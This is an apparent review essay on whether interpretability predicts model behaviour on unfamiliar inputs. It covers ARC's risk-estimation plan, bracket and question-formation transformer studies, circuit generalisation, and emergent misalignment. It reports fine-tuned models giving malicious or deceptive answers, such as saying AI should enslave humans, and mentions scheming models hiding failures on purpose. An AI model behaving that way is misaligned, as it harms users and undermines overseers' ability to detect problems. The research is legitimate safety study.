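David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, wrote a series of posts about the obstacles to its plan, including the difficulty of finding explanations at all. The more ambitious version of the plan worries him, but he is more optimistic about a modest one, in which developers could use estimated probabilities of catastrophe as a training signal. The estimates would not need to be accurate enough to bound the real risk, as long as they fell when the model became safer. He thinks that this could help with failures too rare for ordinary testing, including ones that a scheming model had hidden on purpose, and that researchers could explore it with far simpler tools than ARC has in mind.

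The two versions require different things from an explanation. Developers could still use an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ that should have been 10⁻¹² to judge which of two models is safer, but they could not rely on it as a guarantee.

In its 2026 posts, ARC responds to such doubts mostly by describing how the programme has changed. Winer points out that Matolcsi's series appeared before most of the work on the matching sampling principle and omits much of what ARC now considers central. The principle does help in one respect, because anyone can check whether an estimator beats sampling, as the contest did. Previously there was no agreed test of whether an explanation was good enough. Winer has only tentative ideas about how to find and write down the structure of a trained network, and he describes many of them as half-baked. His best guess is that explanations should take the form of compression,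 perhaps as a series of programs that each generate the network's weights, from a short, slow one to longer and faster ones. For AlphaZero, the shortest program would contain little more than the rules of some board games and the learning algorithm.

The matching sampling principle assumes that we know the distribution of inputs, but nobody can deduce real-world facts such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. Winer would allow sampling here because, he argues, gradient descent has shaped the model's weights to look good to us and may have shaped them to deceive us, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. This is reasonable for inputs that resemble past ones, but predictions about new kinds of input also need a description of those inputs. In the toy network, someone has to think of asking about four-digit numbers. ARC's original scheme partly addresses this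 by searching for the input distributions on which the estimated risk is highest, but the search would have to rely on the estimator in the unfamiliar cases where it is most likely to miss a connection.

Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that, if the programme is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

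## Whether a known mechanism predicts behaviour on new kinds of input

ARC's plan needs explanations that still hold on inputs unlike the training data. Most theories of generalisation, including the description-length bounds and singular learning theory, do not cover such inputs. Interpretability researchers often care most about these inputs, since developers can already test a model on familiar ones. Low training and test error does not establish how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. For example, the two last-digit rules in the toy network agree on every number below 1,000, but only one gives the right answer for 4,721. Interpretability would help if researchers could predict this behaviour from the network's internals.

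### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a known mechanism predicts behaviour on new kinds of input in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training data was consistent with two rules. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

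| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | accept | accept | Yes |
| `((()` | reject | reject | Yes |
| `())(()` | accept | reject | No |

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings like the one in the last row. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires.

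Another 18 models followed neither rule and instead accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of those that should be rejected. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had a single layer and had trained without weight decay. The shortcut resembles the stray +3 in the toy network, except that it arose during training instead of being added deliberately.

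To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at its attention on familiar strings only. Just before the answer, some heads attended strongly to the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones and weakly to all the others, or the reverse. In `())(()`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones only at the third position. The researchers flagged a model if it had a head that separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of the flagged models rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. Of all the models that rejected most of these strings, 68% had been flagged.

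They also made predictions for held-out models. The percentages below are the chance that a method ranks a random nesting model above a random non-nesting model, so guessing would score 50%.

| Basis of the prediction | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out models with a new depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has such a head | 85% | 73% |
| Five general statistics of its attention | 88% | 75% |
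| Its depth, width and weight decay | 95% | 54% |

Knowing only how a model was trained would therefore have given better predictions than looking inside it, as long as similar models were available for comparison. Looking inside helped when the training settings were new, which is the more realistic case because a developer usually has one new model and no near-copies with known behaviour. But 73% is a modest success, since there were two candidate rules and the researchers had chosen both.

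The second task was turning English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and in training these were always the same word. They differed in new sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the main clause's auxiliary is the right one to move. Of 79 models, 59 had an early head that attended to the main auxiliary, and 76% of those 59 moved the right word on the new sentences. That is only a little higher than the share of all 79 models that did so, which the paper's figures imply was about two-thirds.

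### Signs and causes

The heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always help the model apply it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with heads that had always attended to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones got worse at rejecting the unfamiliar strings. Models with heads that had switched between those positions and the others, depending on how the string ended, got *better*, so these heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

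Ablation on familiar inputs would have given little warning of this. It lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of a model's drop was only weakly correlated (0.24) with its change on unfamiliar strings. The researchers suggest that models have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, a component's not mattering on the training distribution is weak evidence that it won't matter on new kinds of input.

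They conclude that predicting behaviour on new inputs is a separate goal from finding causes, and compare it to genetics, where studies found a correlation between red hair and painkiller tolerance. This seems right, but it limits how far the result helps interpretability, because learning that a sign correlates with a rule requires many models whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known. A causal account could in principle work for a single model.

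There is some evidence that causal accounts of a model predict its behaviour on new kinds of input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others, who found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on new ones better than features without such a role. They also cite a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and others of a model that performs a counting task. Gurnee's team tested their account of the mechanism in the right order. They used the model's attention patterns to predict a specific way to make it fail, then constructed a "visual illusion" that confirmed the prediction.

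### Simplified copies

An interpretation of a network omits details that may matter only on new inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this early on. Researchers often reduce a network's activations to their few strongest directions and study those. Friedman's team put the reduced activations back into the network and checked whether the simplified copy still behaved like the original.

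The experiments used transformers that predict closing brackets in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. A simplified copy that kept only four directions in one layer's attention calculation made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the copy often disagreed with it. The strongest directions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but missed finer details needed to predict brackets in unfamiliar strings.

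A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When the researchers forced all the attention onto the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified copy matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than in training. The original was right on about 75% of those strings, and the copy did slightly better.

The same problem appeared in models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was worst where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which seemed to be an induction head, cut agreement with the original model on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But Java code with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket.

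Friedman and colleagues worked with small models and simplified one component at a time. Anani and colleagues later raised a similar concern about whole circuits, warning that they may reflect the examples researchers used to find them more than the concept itself.

New inputs can also help researchers choose between explanations that make the same predictions for old ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model might represent gender directly or use a person's profession as a proxy. Both explanations can be reproduced, and only testing their different predictions on new inputs can show which one should guide a repair. Such tests partly address the identifiability problem, provided someone can think of an input for which the explanations predict different behaviour.

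### A circuit that outperformed its model

Researchers had such an input for one of the best-known circuits in a language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 continues with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit that finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left.

The algorithm should fail if both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore inserted "Mary was happy" before the last sentence. They also tried a version in which Mary's name occurs three times. The percentages below are their average scores, converted to the chance of choosing "Mary" over "John".

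| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 96% |
| Mary twice, John twice | 89% | 94% |
| Mary three times, John twice | 77% | 96% |

The model mostly gave the right answer where the algorithm predicted it would fail, and the isolated circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain.

The circuit succeeded because researchers isolate a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values. In this circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John", because the other connections had mattered little on the original prompts. The isolated circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so it suppresses "John" every time, which is correct. In the whole model, one of the suppressing heads splits its attention between the two repeated names.

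Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits again using the new prompts. They found all the same heads, with extra connections from the added words. The overlap in connections was 92% for the version with two Marys and 85% for the version with three. The list of parts therefore carried over well to the new prompts, but the description of what the parts did was wrong for them. A researcher could have used the original analysis to choose which heads to monitor, but not to predict when the model would fail.

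### From one model to another

A mechanism found in one model is more useful if other models have it too. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that it is unclear what it means for two models to have the same circuit. Their components might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit in similar layers, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights. A claim about one model's circuit can hold for another model in only some of these respects.

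Trott tested two of them on heads that attend to the previous token, which form half of the induction circuit. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random starts for each size. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. A single curve with training time as its only input explained 95% of the variation in the models' strongest previous-token attention. The layer in which the heads appeared varied much more. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more sharply.

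All these models were trained on the same text, so the regular timing may depend on the data as much as on the architecture. In larger models, the induction circuit formed after very different numbers of tokens when trained on different text collections. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which does not show what the model uses them for.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

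The clearest case of unexpected generalisation in language models comes from *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were harmful or deceptive, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

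Their control experiments make the effect harder to explain. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users had asked for it, say for teaching purposes. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference must come from the context. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns something about the intent behind the answers.

They also found that the effect grows when a question looks more like the training data. For example, asking the model to put its answer inside Python code made harmful answers more frequent. The effect did not require safety training, since it appeared in a model that had never had any. Stopping the fine-tuning early is unlikely to prevent it, because the misbehaviour rises while the model is still getting better at the narrow task.

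### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

A model could fit the insecure code by becoming malicious only when it writes code or by becoming malicious in general, and its inductive bias determines which solution it learns. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that training tends towards the general solution because it is more efficient and more stable. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they added a penalty based on KL divergence to the loss to avoid broad misbehaviour. This penalty discourages changes to the model's output probabilities.

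This resembles the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, and some independent evidence fits it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and tried different learning-rate schedules, hoping to reach a less harmful solution. None produced clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. They changed only the schedule, so other changes to training might still lead to a less harmful solution.

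Efficiency and stability explain part of the effect. If training favours efficient solutions, we should expect a general solution when it is more efficient. But this does not explain why general malice would be more efficient than malice confined to code. The reason is presumably something the model learned before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discuss one possibility, that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful answer, so strengthening one of them for code strengthens it everywhere. Researchers using sparse autoencoders found a "toxic persona" feature that behaves this way.

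For the account to predict anything, someone would have to use the original model, before fine-tuning it, to compute how hard each of the two solutions is to learn. The computation should also show that the narrow solution becomes easier to learn when users ask for the insecure code. Otherwise, saying that the broad solution is easier comes close to restating that training finds it.

### Predictions from the model before fine-tuning

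Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, averaged the original model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts. They then measured how far its activations on each of 822 other prompts lay from that average, and predicted that the closest prompts would get the most harmful answers after fine-tuning.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. For the models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour spreads in an orderly way, but the figure overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness, for three reasons. The researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also report the result from each model's best-performing layer, although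 many other layers showed the same trend. And in three of the four datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to predict scores on individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation, which is probably a fairer guide to how much we can know in advance about a particular question.

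Distance also doesn't explain how the model produces the harmful answers, though it helps to predict where they will appear. The main proposed mechanism is a single *misalignment direction* in the activations. Soligo and colleagues had found that this direction was much the same in models fine-tuned on different datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for similar datasets. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. But the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

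They then removed directions from the version trained on medical advice, which gave harmful answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that version lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in the version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A repair based on the mechanism in one fine-tuned version therefore made another version of the same model worse.

The form of the training data matters as well as its content. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misbehaviour fell by about half on average. In a related case, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to stop the misbehaviour almost at once, but that this depended largely on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could again make the models misbehave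 and recover repeatedly.

Small changes to a question can also change how harmful the answers are. Li, Dai and colleagues added random tokens to the end of Betley's eight questions, which hardly changes their meaning. The harmfulness of the answers still varied by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model, and distance from the training data barely predicted it. A direction fitted to the earlier 822 prompts predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. But fitting that direction required the fine-tuned model's scores on those prompts, so nobody could use it to decide whether the fine-tuning was safe before doing it.
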